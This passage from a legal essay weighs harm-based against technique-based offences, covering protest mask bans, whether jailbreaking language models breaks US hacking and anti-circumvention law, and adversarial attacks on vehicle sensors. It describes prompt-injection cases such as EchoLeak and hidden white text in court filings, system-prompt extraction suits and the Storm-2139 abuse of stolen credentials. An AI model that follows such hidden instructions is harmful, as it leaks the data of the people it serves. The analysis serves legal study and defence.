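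The factsheet describes the aim as preventing protesters from hiding their identity to avoid conviction for crimes committed in the area, but the Act does not limit the offence to that purpose. Section 60AA at least requires the officer to reasonably believe that the person is wearing the item wholly or mainly to hide her identity. Parliament left even this test out of the new offence, although it could have closed the loophole without doing so. It could have made it an offence to cover one's face in a designated area *in order to* avoid identification for a crime, though that would have been harder to prove.

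The law responds to a real problem. *Why are far-right masked men protesting at British ports?* (Fox, 2026) reported that in early September 2026, hundreds of protesters in balaclavas blocked roads and clashed with police in Portsmouth after a small boat carrying migrants landed. Dal Babu, a former Metropolitan Police chief superintendent, welcomed the Act in GB News' *Protesters who climb on national memorials to face prison*, saying that some demonstrators used the anonymity of masks to attack the police.

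The new powers seem to have had some effect. Police warned that they could arrest anyone in a face covering at two rival gatherings in Portsmouth on 12 September, and Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully* reported that no protesters at either gathering wore masks. It is less clear how much the ban helped keep the peace, because the police also turned out in large numbers and assigned each side its own location.

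Evidence about who gets arrested is still anecdotal. Hits Radio's *Three arrested in Portsmouth protest face charges* reports that one of the people charged after a Portsmouth protest that month was a 76-year-old man, due in court on 14 September for concealing his identity. Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police authorised the same powers for events in London on 25 October. Neither report includes an arrest rate for masked protesters or the number who were planning a crime.

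The rights case against the offence starts from the fact that most protests seldom turn violent. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025), written while the Act was still a bill, notes that police arrested only 24 people for violence, roughly one in 6,000, at a rally of about 150,000 led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Arrests understate violence, and masked people may well be more violent than the rest of a crowd. Even so, the figures suggest that a ban covering a whole crowd would probably fail Husak's requirement that most people who break a rule cause harm or create an unjustified risk.

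The condition that offences be likely doesn't narrow the law much either because, as Whetton notes, any offence counts, even a non-violent one. At the pro-Palestinian protest in London on 4 October 2025, police made nearly 500 arrests, only one of them for common assault. A similar protest could easily meet the condition even if everybody expected it to be peaceful. The officer must also think a designation expedient, but that is a low standard for a restriction that people can be imprisoned for breaching.

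A mask can also be part of a protester's message. In *Ibragimova v Russia* (2022), a woman had protested alone in a green knitted balaclava like those worn by the punk group Pussy Riot, whose members' convictions she opposed. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of her freedom of expression and criticised the Russian court for ignoring what the balaclava symbolised. In *Russ v Germany* (2025), the court found that convicting a protester over a visor bearing the words "smash capitalism" disproportionately interfered with freedom of assembly. The German courts had not examined carefully whether such a crude visor posed a threat to anyone.

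Some mask bans may still be lawful under those rulings, but the rulings suggest that a British court should ask why the police designated an area and what a particular covering meant, and that a conviction based only on a covered face could be overturned. The Act's defences cover health, religion and work, but not political expression, so a protester in an Extinction Rebellion mask about air pollution would have to rely on human rights law. So would someone who covers part of her face with a keffiyeh, the scarf many people wear in solidarity with Palestinians, unless she can show a religious purpose.

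Anonymity also matters to people who fear that an employer will learn their politics, or whose immigration status is precarious, as Whetton points out. British police kept 66 entries on the attendance of John Catt, a peaceful campaigner in his nineties, at protests. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that holding them indefinitely had violated his right to privacy. Those records were compiled without face recognition, but automatic matching could make it easy to compile similar ones for an entire crowd. Russia has already used the technology to track down a peaceful protester. In Britain, the head of the Metropolitan Police had said by late 2025 that live face recognition had not yet been used at protests, and that any such use would have to take account of its chilling effect.

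ABC News' *Federal lawsuit challenges mask ban in suburban New York county* reported that legislator Howard Kopel justified Nassau's ban by pointing to antisemitic incidents since October 2023, "often perpetrated by those in masks". The NYCLU replied that ["Police should respond to a person's actions, not their attire."] That is sound advice about harassment, which is illegal with or without a mask, but it is less convincing when the mask keeps anyone from finding the harasser. New York State's offence addresses that problem without criminalising every anonymous protester, which may explain why the American Jewish Committee (AJC) supported it too.

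Another option is to regulate the effect of a covering on other people. Eichler (2026) reports in *Nottingham cracks down on anti-social face coverings* that the city planned powers against the *intimidating* use of face coverings. Make-up that only a computer reacts to would rarely intimidate anyone, so such a rule should not affect it. But some people find any masked stranger intimidating, so a badly drafted rule could make wearers guilty of an offence just because someone was afraid of them.

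### When the police wear the masks

New York passed another mask law in 2026, this time for law enforcement officers. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Laws repealed* (2026), in force since 26 June, cover police, peace officers and federal law enforcement officers. A "face covering" is any item used to conceal, disguise or obscure facial identity. Exceptions include medical masks, motorcycle helmets, religious garments, undercover disguises, sunglasses and facial hair.

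Here the wearer's job decides whether the mask is lawful. A masked protester and a masked officer may both want to avoid being named online and have reason to fear harassment. But the officer, unlike the protester, can detain people and use force on the state's behalf, and someone who wants to complain about him needs to know who he is. A rule based only on the covering, or only on the intent to be anonymous, would have to treat them alike.

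The law soon ran into limits on a state's power to regulate federal officers. On 3 August a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing the ban against federal immigration agents (Kovac, 2026, *Federal judge rules against NYS mask ban for ICE agents*). The governor and attorney general said they were reviewing their legal options. In April, a federal appeals court had similarly blocked California's requirement that officers wear identification. California Courts' *California’s second ICE mask ban attempt appears dead under new ruling* (2026) concluded that the state's second attempt to ban masks on federal immigration officers would probably fail too.

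## When is jailbreaking a model a crime?

One person might jailbreak a language model to get malicious software, and another to get a rude limerick. Both commit the same offence if the law prohibits getting past a model's refusal. If the law instead requires harm, it doesn't apply to either of them until somebody runs the software, and by then the first person may have done something more serious than the jailbreak.

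### The argument that it is hacking

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that a user who gets around a model's content restrictions can commit the access offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He calls this prompt injection, but his examples are of users jailbreaking a model for themselves.

Kilovaty starts from *Van Buren*, which made liability depend on whether a gate in the computer was up or down. He says every generative AI system has code that separates permissible content from forbidden content, and he treats that code as a gate. A user who knowingly bypasses it therefore has no authorisation for the content they reach. The offence also requires the user to obtain information. Kilovaty thinks the model's answer counts, because it makes little difference whether the computer had already stored the information or generated it in response. The access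 must also be intentional. People sometimes get forbidden answers by accident, but the wording of a request can show that the user was trying to get them.

The steps about information and intention are fairly safe, but the step about authorisation is much weaker. Kilovaty wrote in a 2024 essay that the user acts without authorisation. In *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), he says instead that the user exceeds his authorisation by reaching portions of the AI that its developers had not opened to him. The later account fits a paying customer better, since he plainly has permission to use the model, but a court would have to identify which portion he had entered.

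Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, distinguishes a real barrier in code from a mere "speed bump". Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to generative AI, and suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorisation that focuses more on the user's state of mind and the nature of the content. He writes that if somebody generates malicious code, deepfake pornography or child abuse images, the content matters more than whether the barrier was good enough. He would prosecute only a limited set of dangerous cases.

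This shifts the focus from technique towards harm, or at least danger, because malicious code hurts nobody until somebody runs it. It is a sensible view of who deserves punishment, but the CFAA does little to support it. As Kilovaty notes, the access offence becomes a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, and the Act does not distinguish dangerous information from information that is only confidential. His essay leaves out a better test in the statute, which also makes the offence a felony if the offender committed it to further another crime or a civil wrong. That test would distinguish someone who wants malicious software for a robbery from someone who wants a limerick, regardless of what either answer is worth.

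Once the content matters most, it is hard to see why the jailbreak should matter at all. Suppose two men obtain the same working malicious code, one by jailbreaking a commercial chatbot and the other by asking a downloaded model that nobody trained to refuse. On Kilovaty's theory, only the first has broken the CFAA, although the code is equally dangerous in both cases. The limerick's author bypassed the same kind of barrier as the first man. If the content is the reason to punish the first man and spare the limerick's author, it is an equally good reason to punish the second man.

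### Is a refusal a gate?

Kilovaty calls content restrictions "hard-coded", which is misleading for a trained refusal. Developers train a model on examples until a refusal is by far the most likely response to certain requests, rather than writing a line of code that forbids the answer. The same calculation produces both refusals and answers.

Suppose that a model refuses a particular question 98% of the time. If 1,000 people with the same kind of account innocently ask it in the same words, about 20 will get an answer. It would be strange to say that the gate was open only to those 20. A password check would give all 1,000 people the same result, and explaining why they needed access wouldn't change it. But when a model refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, she may explain why she needs to know and get a full answer. Nobody would call her a hacker, even though she deliberately changed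 her wording to get past a refusal.

Kilovaty also relies on an analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker hides commands in what should be ordinary text and gets a database to carry them out. Kerr considers that attack illegal. But a database's designers can keep commands separate from customers' text, so the attacker makes the software do something its design rules out. Language models have no such boundary, as the hidden text in the CV showed. Schneier (2024) explains in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that nobody can add one, and two years later the lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) still found no reliable one in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. A chatbot is supposed to follow instructions in its user's text, and the person jailbreaking it is giving it instructions.

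Many products add filters to the model's trained refusals. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar describe a typical arrangement in which one filter checks the request before it reaches the model and another checks the answer before the user sees it. A separate filter looks more like a barrier than a trained refusal does, because it can block text whatever the model would have done. But it restricts what the model may discuss with someone who is already using it. A login page, which controls who may use the model, is much closer to what the Supreme Court had in mind.

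### An arguable case, and a free-speech defence

Albert and her co-authors are more cautious than Kilovaty. They think the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive. They consider liability almost certain if someone has no permission to use a model at all and gets past a login to extract information from it. For someone with an account, liability depends on what counts as a separate "area" of the system, and they read *Van Buren* as supporting two answers.

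Some passages in the judgment refer to *entering* an area. On that reading, a user who only types into a box he is allowed to use has not entered anything. Albert and colleagues compare him to a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools the person inside into telling him a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information from areas that are "off limits", which might cover anything the developer told the model to withhold. The first reading is better, because if "off limits" includes whatever the company would prefer users not to see, the limit on access becomes a rule about use, and *Van Buren* held that breaking a rule about use is not enough for a crime.

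They also suggest that liability would widen if courts treated a language model as a powerful database with no separate areas. It seems more likely to narrow, because a user with permission to query the database would have no other area to enter without permission.

The table gives their view of four kinds of attack. The rows about hidden instructions concern indirect prompt injection.

| Attack | Access offence | Damage offence |
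|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own request extracts information | Almost certain if he has no permission to use the model, arguable if he has an account | Unlikely, because disclosing information does not damage a computer |
| Hidden instructions extract information | Less likely, because an innocent user does the accessing | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| The attacker's own request disrupts or corrupts the system | Arguable, if he also obtains information | Likely, if it affects other users |
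| Hidden instructions disrupt or corrupt the system | Uncertain, because he acts through somebody else | Possible, but his intention is harder to establish |

The emphasis on other users improves on Siva Kumar's 2020 paper, which treated repurposing an image classifier as damage. Under the newer test, an ordinary jailbreak that affects only the user's own conversation would probably not count as damage.

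A defendant could also invoke the First Amendment. American courts have held that even source code is protected speech, though the government may regulate what the code does. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority used the CFAA to try to stop students from giving a talk about how to ride the Boston subway for free, arguing that the talk would transmit information that damaged its computers. The judge thought that "information" in the Act probably meant something technical, such as a program or a command, but the parties settled before he could explain this reading further. Albert and colleagues think a prosecution under the damage offence for a sentence in plain English would probably fail, because the prohibition would also threaten a great deal of protected speech.

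One obvious objection to protecting prompts as speech is that a prompt works as an instruction to a machine, and one appeals court has denied protection to instructions that people were meant to follow mechanically. I expect that objection to succeed against someone who sends a request purely to crash a service. It is weaker against a user who wants to read the answer, because both the question and the answer are language that a person uses to learn something.

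Companies have begun to argue in civil court that unwelcome prompts are hacking. Albert and colleagues note that OpenAI told a New York court in 2024 that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles. A rule based on technique would struggle to distinguish a newspaper pursuing such a claim from a thief.

In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, accused a founder of its rival Pathway of trying dozens of times to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave. It alleged that he had registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that he was a Canadian doctor with no American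 number, that he had used his own name, and that a single 15-minute chat on a free public website had revealed nothing. Pathway also said that OpenEvidence's head of engineering had posed as a doctor to try Pathway's product.

No judge decided who was right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that it also settled with a third competitor. Pathway's best argument, that it had obtained nothing, would be less useful in a criminal court because the CFAA also punishes attempts.

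### Turning somebody else's assistant against her

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot for himself breaks the company's rules and may cost it money or embarrass it. He wrongs anyone else only later, through what he does with the answer. Indirect prompt injection has a victim from the start. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant read her email, and a stranger sends her a message with hidden instructions to forward her bank statements. She never agreed to share them with the stranger. Bush and Gray describe a real weakness of this kind, EchoLeak, in which a malicious email reportedly made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data from connected business services without anyone noticing.

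Hacking law seems to fit jailbreaking better than it fits planting hidden instructions, even though jailbreaking is the less serious wrong. The jailbreaker uses the company's computer himself, whereas the stranger who hides instructions, like the attacker who misled the shopping assistant, never uses the account. Albert and colleagues therefore consider liability for hidden instructions less likely.

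The gap is probably smaller in a criminal case than they suggest. Under a general federal statute, section 2(b) of title 18, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had. The stranger would commit the access offence if he opened the woman's mailbox, so he should also be liable if he gets her software to open it for him. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers him more directly, because its access offence applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

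Courts have dealt with hidden instructions aimed at them without using hacking law. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided in Connecticut in August 2026, a man representing himself filed motions containing white text on a white background that told any AI reviewing them to agree with him. The judge, who was reading on paper, noticed the odd gaps and withdrew the man's right to file electronically. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish such an attempt against a court. They also describe a Brazilian case from May in which a tribunal fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim.

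The Connecticut judge compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side could neither see nor answer. He did not need to find that any software had obeyed it, so the sanction punished conduct without requiring a harmful result. It avoided the usual problem with technique-based rules because it was based on the duty of honesty that everyone who files a document owes the court. Someone who tells his own chatbot to ignore its instructions owes nobody a comparable duty, except perhaps under a contract.

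### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used customers' stolen credentials to get into its AI services and had altered what the services would produce. It also alleged that they had sold access to others, along with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

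Microsoft alleged that the defendants violated the CFAA, anti-circumvention law, trademark law and racketeering law, and interfered with its property and business under Virginia law. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer people to the criminal authorities.

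The stolen credentials make this an easier case than most jailbreaking. A person who logs in with somebody else's key has no permission to use the system, so the CFAA claim would be strong even if he had requested only harmless images. The suit is therefore poor evidence that bypassing safeguards is an offence in itself. It also shows that hacking law protects the owner of the computers. Microsoft could sue, but the celebrities, who had probably suffered most, were not parties.

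### A law against getting round locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is close to a pure technique-based rule. It prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately prohibits supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. Violating either prohibition can lead to a civil suit, but it is a crime only if the offender acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison.

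Appeals courts disagree over whether section 1201 requires a link to copyright infringement, the harm Congress was trying to prevent. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain made garage-door openers with software that kept changing the code, and it sued Skylink for selling a remote control that opened the doors anyway. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because people who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software, and it held that section 1201 covers only access reasonably related to infringement.

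The Ninth Circuit refused to require a link between circumvention and copyright infringement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* while its owner was away, and had designed it to avoid the game's detection software. The court held that players who used the program were not infringing copyright, but that MDY had still broken the ban on supplying circumvention tools. Pathway Medical, citing *Chamberlain*, told the Massachusetts court that circumvention must constitute or facilitate infringement, but that is not the law in the western states.

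*MDY* is truer to the statute's text, which bans circumvention without mentioning infringement. *Chamberlain* produces the more sensible result, because without a required link to infringement, a manufacturer could add a few lines of copyrighted software to a garage door and sue anyone who opened it in an unapproved way. If a law against jailbreaking bans getting round a safeguard without specifying what the safeguard must protect, judges will have to choose between enforcing it against harmless people and adding a condition themselves.

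Neither court's test should matter for most jailbreaking, because the refusal does not block access to a suitable copyrighted work. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that copyright does not protect most model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or most model output. A system prompt is more likely to be protected, since a person may have written it.

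The US Copyright Office considered the technique itself in 2024, during the review it holds every three years to recommend temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing access controls. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss had asked for an exemption that would let researchers bypass these controls on generative AI to study bias and share their methods. The Office recommended refusing it and suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to deal with the problem. The Librarian of Congress accepted all the Office's recommendations that October.

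The reasons for the refusal were more helpful to researchers than the result. The Office found that section 1201 "does not inhibit" the proposed research to the extent that it gets past a model's safeguards through prompts or further training. According to Pathway Medical, the Office reached this finding because hostile prompts are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the finding as confirmation that jailbreaking alone does not break the law. However, the finding does not bind the courts or address the CFAA.

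A federal judge in New York took a similarly narrow view of barriers in December 2025. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of circumventing its websites' robots.txt files, which ask automated programs to keep out. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that the judge held that such a file is not a technological measure under the Act, and that OpenAI had not circumvented anything in any case. A model's refusal is a stronger obstacle, because it usually works whether or not the user cooperates. Still, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that ignoring a written request to keep out is lawful while asking a chatbot a deceptive question is hacking.

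Researchers may get another chance to ask for an exemption from the ban. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the latest requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026. Exemptions the Office renews in this round will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Punishing the output or the tool

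Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones in statutes, rather than leave this to companies' terms of use. Such a statute can prohibit a model's output, the use of that output, or a tool made to produce it, whether or not anyone jailbroke the model.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using a freely available image generator to make obscene pictures of children. The charges concern the output and do not depend on whether he got past any company's refusal. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures, because the Supreme Court has long protected the possession of obscene material at home. He let the charges of producing them and sending them to a minor go ahead, and the prosecution appealed the dismissal. An output offence therefore avoids arguments about whether the user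 bypassed a barrier, but in America it can meet a constitutional obstacle when the user keeps the output at home.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 applies later, when someone publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. For AI-made images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publication caused harm, including psychological harm, or that the publisher intended it to. The Act suits the Storm-2139 images much better than the CFAA does, because it protects the person in the picture and treats a user who jailbroke a commercial model the same as one who used a model with no safeguards. It does not prohibit making such an image and keeping it.

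Britain has gone further by banning a tool itself. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone has used the generator. This ban on possession is easier to defend than one on scarves that defeat cameras, because such a generator has one core function and its owner loses nothing of value by obeying the law.

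The words "made or adapted" cover a model that somebody has retrained on abuse images, but they should exclude a general-purpose model that a determined user could misuse. Someone who jailbreaks a general-purpose model to create such an image commits the separate offence of making the image, under a British law dating from 1978. A general ban on jailbreaking tools would be much harder to draft in this way, because a criminal and a company testing its own product can use the same prompts.

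Governments can also act against the company that supplies the model, without having to show that any user committed a crime. The US government acted against a provider in June 2026, after a reported bypass of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. However, Bush and Gray advise businesses to assume that some attacks will succeed, since no protection inside a model reliably stops them all. A rule that penalised providers for every successful jailbreak would therefore penalise every provider, while a rule requiring reasonable precautions would leave courts to decide how strong a refusal has to be.

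## When does misleading a vehicle's sensors become a crime?

A driverless car can act on its own mistakes within a second, whereas a chatbot's answer hurts nobody until a person acts on it. Legislatures have often punished interference with vehicles before anyone is injured, though they wrote several of these offences without driverless cars in mind. What a prosecutor must prove varies considerably between offences, which matters because most attempts to hide a road sign from the software failed in the best tests on real cars.

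### False signs, false echoes and blocked sensors

An altered sign misleads the software that classifies what a car's cameras see. Other sensors measure distance. A laser sensor, or lidar, sends out a pulse of light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A light echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. If light from another source reaches the sensor after 100 billionths of a second, the car may register an obstacle at 15 metres that isn't there. Radar measures distance in much the same way, using radio waves. A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. A stronger false signal can make it locate the car on the wrong street, whereas jamming only obscures the real signal with noise.

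People can also block a sensor with paint, mud or an object. If the car detects that the sensor has failed, it may slow down or stop, which is safe in a car park but may not be on a motorway. If it doesn't, it may drive straight past something it should have responded to. Comparing several sensors makes a car harder to fool, though a laser sensor is little help in reading the number on a speed limit sign.

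### How well altered signs work on real cars

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) made stop signs the standard example. Ivan Evtimov, who later wrote with Calo about hacking law, co-wrote it. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their classifier gave the sign the wrong label they were aiming for in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle.

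That classifier only had to label a picture of a sign, whereas a car's software has the harder job of finding the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the same attack did not work on the usual software for finding objects in a scene. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described what its authors called the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Their altered signs consistently fooled the system in real driving, but they tested only that one.

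The best evidence on cars already on the market comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 and drove them at 5 miles an hour across an empty rooftop car park towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They made stickers for the signs with three published methods, using two publicly available sign-recognition models in place of the carmakers' secret software. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when its driver needed to know about it. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so the three methods and two models gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times.

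Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and the other two worked every time, both against the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6 runs in 90, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. One of the successful stickers used the method from the 2017 experiment, which had fooled unfamiliar software only 18.9% of the time in the original paper's tests. A method's success rate in the laboratory, whether high or low, was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work on a car.

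Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that many cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

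Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker defeats each one 90% of the time. The car misses the sign with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the sticker works only half the time, that probability falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A fake sign that fools the car on only 10% of its chances will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real chances aren't independent, because a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some published attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

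The tests covered driver-assistance systems on sunny afternoons, not robotaxis in traffic, and a human driver could still have seen the stop sign. The tests also involved attackers who could not practise on the target, but someone who owns the same model of car could keep trying patterns until one worked.

### An attack that could not have worked

Suppose a saboteur puts a sticker on a stop sign, hoping to cause a crash, but it has no effect on any passing car. A rule that requires injury does not apply to him, but the law of attempts does. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts made the offence impossible. Under the Model Penal Code, his liability depends on the circumstances as he believed them to be. His incompetence is no defence, though it might make a jury doubt that he seriously meant to hurt anyone.

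A teenager who misleads a car's sensors only to film how it reacts has not attempted to injure anybody. In England and Wales, the most likely charge against him is under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988. It applies to anyone who intentionally puts something on or over a road, or interferes with a vehicle or traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The danger must also be obvious to a reasonable person. Danger means a risk of injury or of serious damage to property, but neither has to happen. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

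Section 22A is easiest to apply to the crudest method, pulling the sign down. It is harder to apply to subtle techniques because the danger must be "obvious" to a reasonable person, and most people who saw a few small stickers on a legible stop sign would not think them dangerous. But the court must credit the reasonable person with whatever the accused knew. If an engineer has tested a pattern and watched a car miss the sign, the danger is obvious to anyone with her knowledge. The teenager only believes that his pattern works, and if he is wrong, he has no knowledge of a danger for the court to take into account. A court would therefore probably convict the engineer under section 22A and might well acquit the teenager.

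I think the teenager should be acquitted of endangering road users if he endangered nobody and did not want to. He might still be guilty of criminal damage. English courts have treated even water-soluble paint on a pavement as damage, so a sticker that a council has to scrape off could be enough. The prosecution can prove that offence from what he did to the council's sign, without knowing anything about the software in passing cars.

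### Lasers, pilots and jammers

Banning an act outright can leave prosecutors with less to prove, as American law on lasers and aircraft shows. A long-standing federal sabotage law punishes people who interfere with anyone operating an aircraft, but only if they intend to endanger someone or act with reckless disregard for human life. In February 2012 Congress added a simpler offence to the US Code, *Aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft*. Anyone who knowingly aims the beam at an aircraft or its flight path can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the beam reached the cockpit or that the pilot noticed it.

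Sergio Rodriguez, a Californian, pointed a laser at a police helicopter. A jury convicted him of both offences, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2015), an appeals court overturned the sabotage conviction because the evidence did not show reckless disregard for life. He seemed to have been playing with the laser to see how far it would reach. His conviction for aiming it stood. The simpler aiming offence works well because hardly anyone has a good reason to point a laser at an aircraft, so a ban barely restricts innocent people.

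Its wording is less suited to sensor spoofing. Congress defined a laser pointer as a device whose beam is designed for pointing at or highlighting things. A device built to send false echoes to a sensor arguably falls outside that definition, even if its beam is more dangerous. The offence also covers only aircraft, so it does not apply to attacks on driverless cars.

Britain's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* covers road vehicles as well as trains, boats and aircraft. According to the Commons Library (2018), Parliament was responding to years of concern, particularly among airline pilots, about people shining laser pens at aircraft. It is an offence to shine a laser towards a vehicle that is moving or ready to move if the beam dazzles or distracts, or is likely to dazzle or distract, "a person with ...". The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intention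 to endanger the vehicle, as Police Professional's *Harsher sentences for misuse of lasers to avoid catastrophic incidents* reported when ministers introduced the bill. The accused has a defence if he had a reasonable excuse, or if he did not mean to shine the laser at the vehicle and took all reasonable precautions.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, led to new legislation. It concluded that the laser offence, which requires dazzling or distracting a person with control of a vehicle, would not apply to an automated vehicle without such a person. A passenger in the back seat makes no difference, because she does not control the car. The case is harder when someone in the driving seat could take over but is reading a newspaper. He might count as a person with control, but a beam that confuses only the laser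 sensor on the roof does not dazzle or distract him.

Parliament defined the offence by its effect on a person, which was sensible when every vehicle had a driver. It could extend the offence to automated systems by adding "or a system controlling the vehicle". Until then, prosecutors in England and Wales can use section 22A if the danger is obvious. The Law Commissions think that section covers using lasers to confuse a laser sensor.

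American law prohibits wilfully interfering with licensed or government radio communications, including signals from the government's navigation satellites. The ban applies whatever the person's motive and whether or not anyone is in danger. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a penalty of almost $32,000 for a New Jersey man whose jammer had disrupted a satellite-based landing aid at Newark airport. He had installed it to stop his employer from tracking his company truck. Like the demonstrator, he wanted to avoid surveillance, but his jammer's effects could not be limited to his employer's tracker. That is a good reason to treat jamming more strictly than face paint. However, radio law does not cover someone who misleads a car with light or a printed sign.

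### What Britain changed for driverless cars

The Law Commissions concluded that most conceivable ways of interfering with automated vehicles were already crimes, from obstructing the highway to hacking the software. They proposed only modest changes.

Section 25 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 prohibits tampering with a vehicle's brakes or "other part of its mechanism" without lawful authority or reasonable cause. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the tampering caused danger. The Law Commissions wanted the offence to cover sensors and software expressly, and 87% of those who responded to the proposal agreed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made a similar change, in force since 1 January 2026. A vehicle's mechanism now includes equipment designed to enable or assist control of its motion by something other than a person inside it, as well as the equipment's software and data. A camera that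 feeds the driving software should qualify. Painting over its lens is therefore probably tampering, but holding a misleading picture in front of it may not be, because that leaves the equipment unchanged.

Some people wanted the tampering offence to also protect the infrastructure that driverless cars rely on, such as beacons and networks. Although 86% of respondents to that question saw merit in the idea, the Commissions rejected it. They reasoned that dangerous interference was already an offence under section 22A and that damage was already criminal damage. That left only conduct such as splashing mud on a road sign without creating much danger, which they did not think should be a crime. The Commissions were right to reject a wider ban on technique that would have added only trivial cases.

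They did want a more serious offence when interference kills or badly injures someone. Prosecutors could already charge manslaughter, but the legal basis was doubtful. In *R v Meeking* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a passenger who had pulled on the handbrake while her husband was driving, causing a crash that killed him. The prosecution had relied on her breach of section 22A. Critics objected that section 22A is essentially a crime of negligence, and that negligence should not be enough to support that kind of manslaughter charge.

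Parliament adopted the proposal as a new section 22B, which ministers have yet to bring into force. The offence will carry up to 14 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the accused breached section 22A, that the breach caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and that the infraction caused death or serious injury. The accused must have intended to interfere with the vehicle, road or equipment, but need not have wanted the injury or realised that it might happen.

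This adds a harm-based offence to an endangerment offence, and whether the penalty rises from seven years to 14 depends partly on luck. The Commissions faced the same objection when they proposed heavier penalties for companies whose concealment of safety problems leads to a death. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, said that the seriousness of the offence should depend on the company's state of mind and what it had left out. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, admitted that punishing bad outcomes more severely was irrational, but called this part of "our natural human moral compass". The Commissions agreed with the public's instinct that consequences matter. They also wanted the charge to include the death, so that the victim would be central to the trial.

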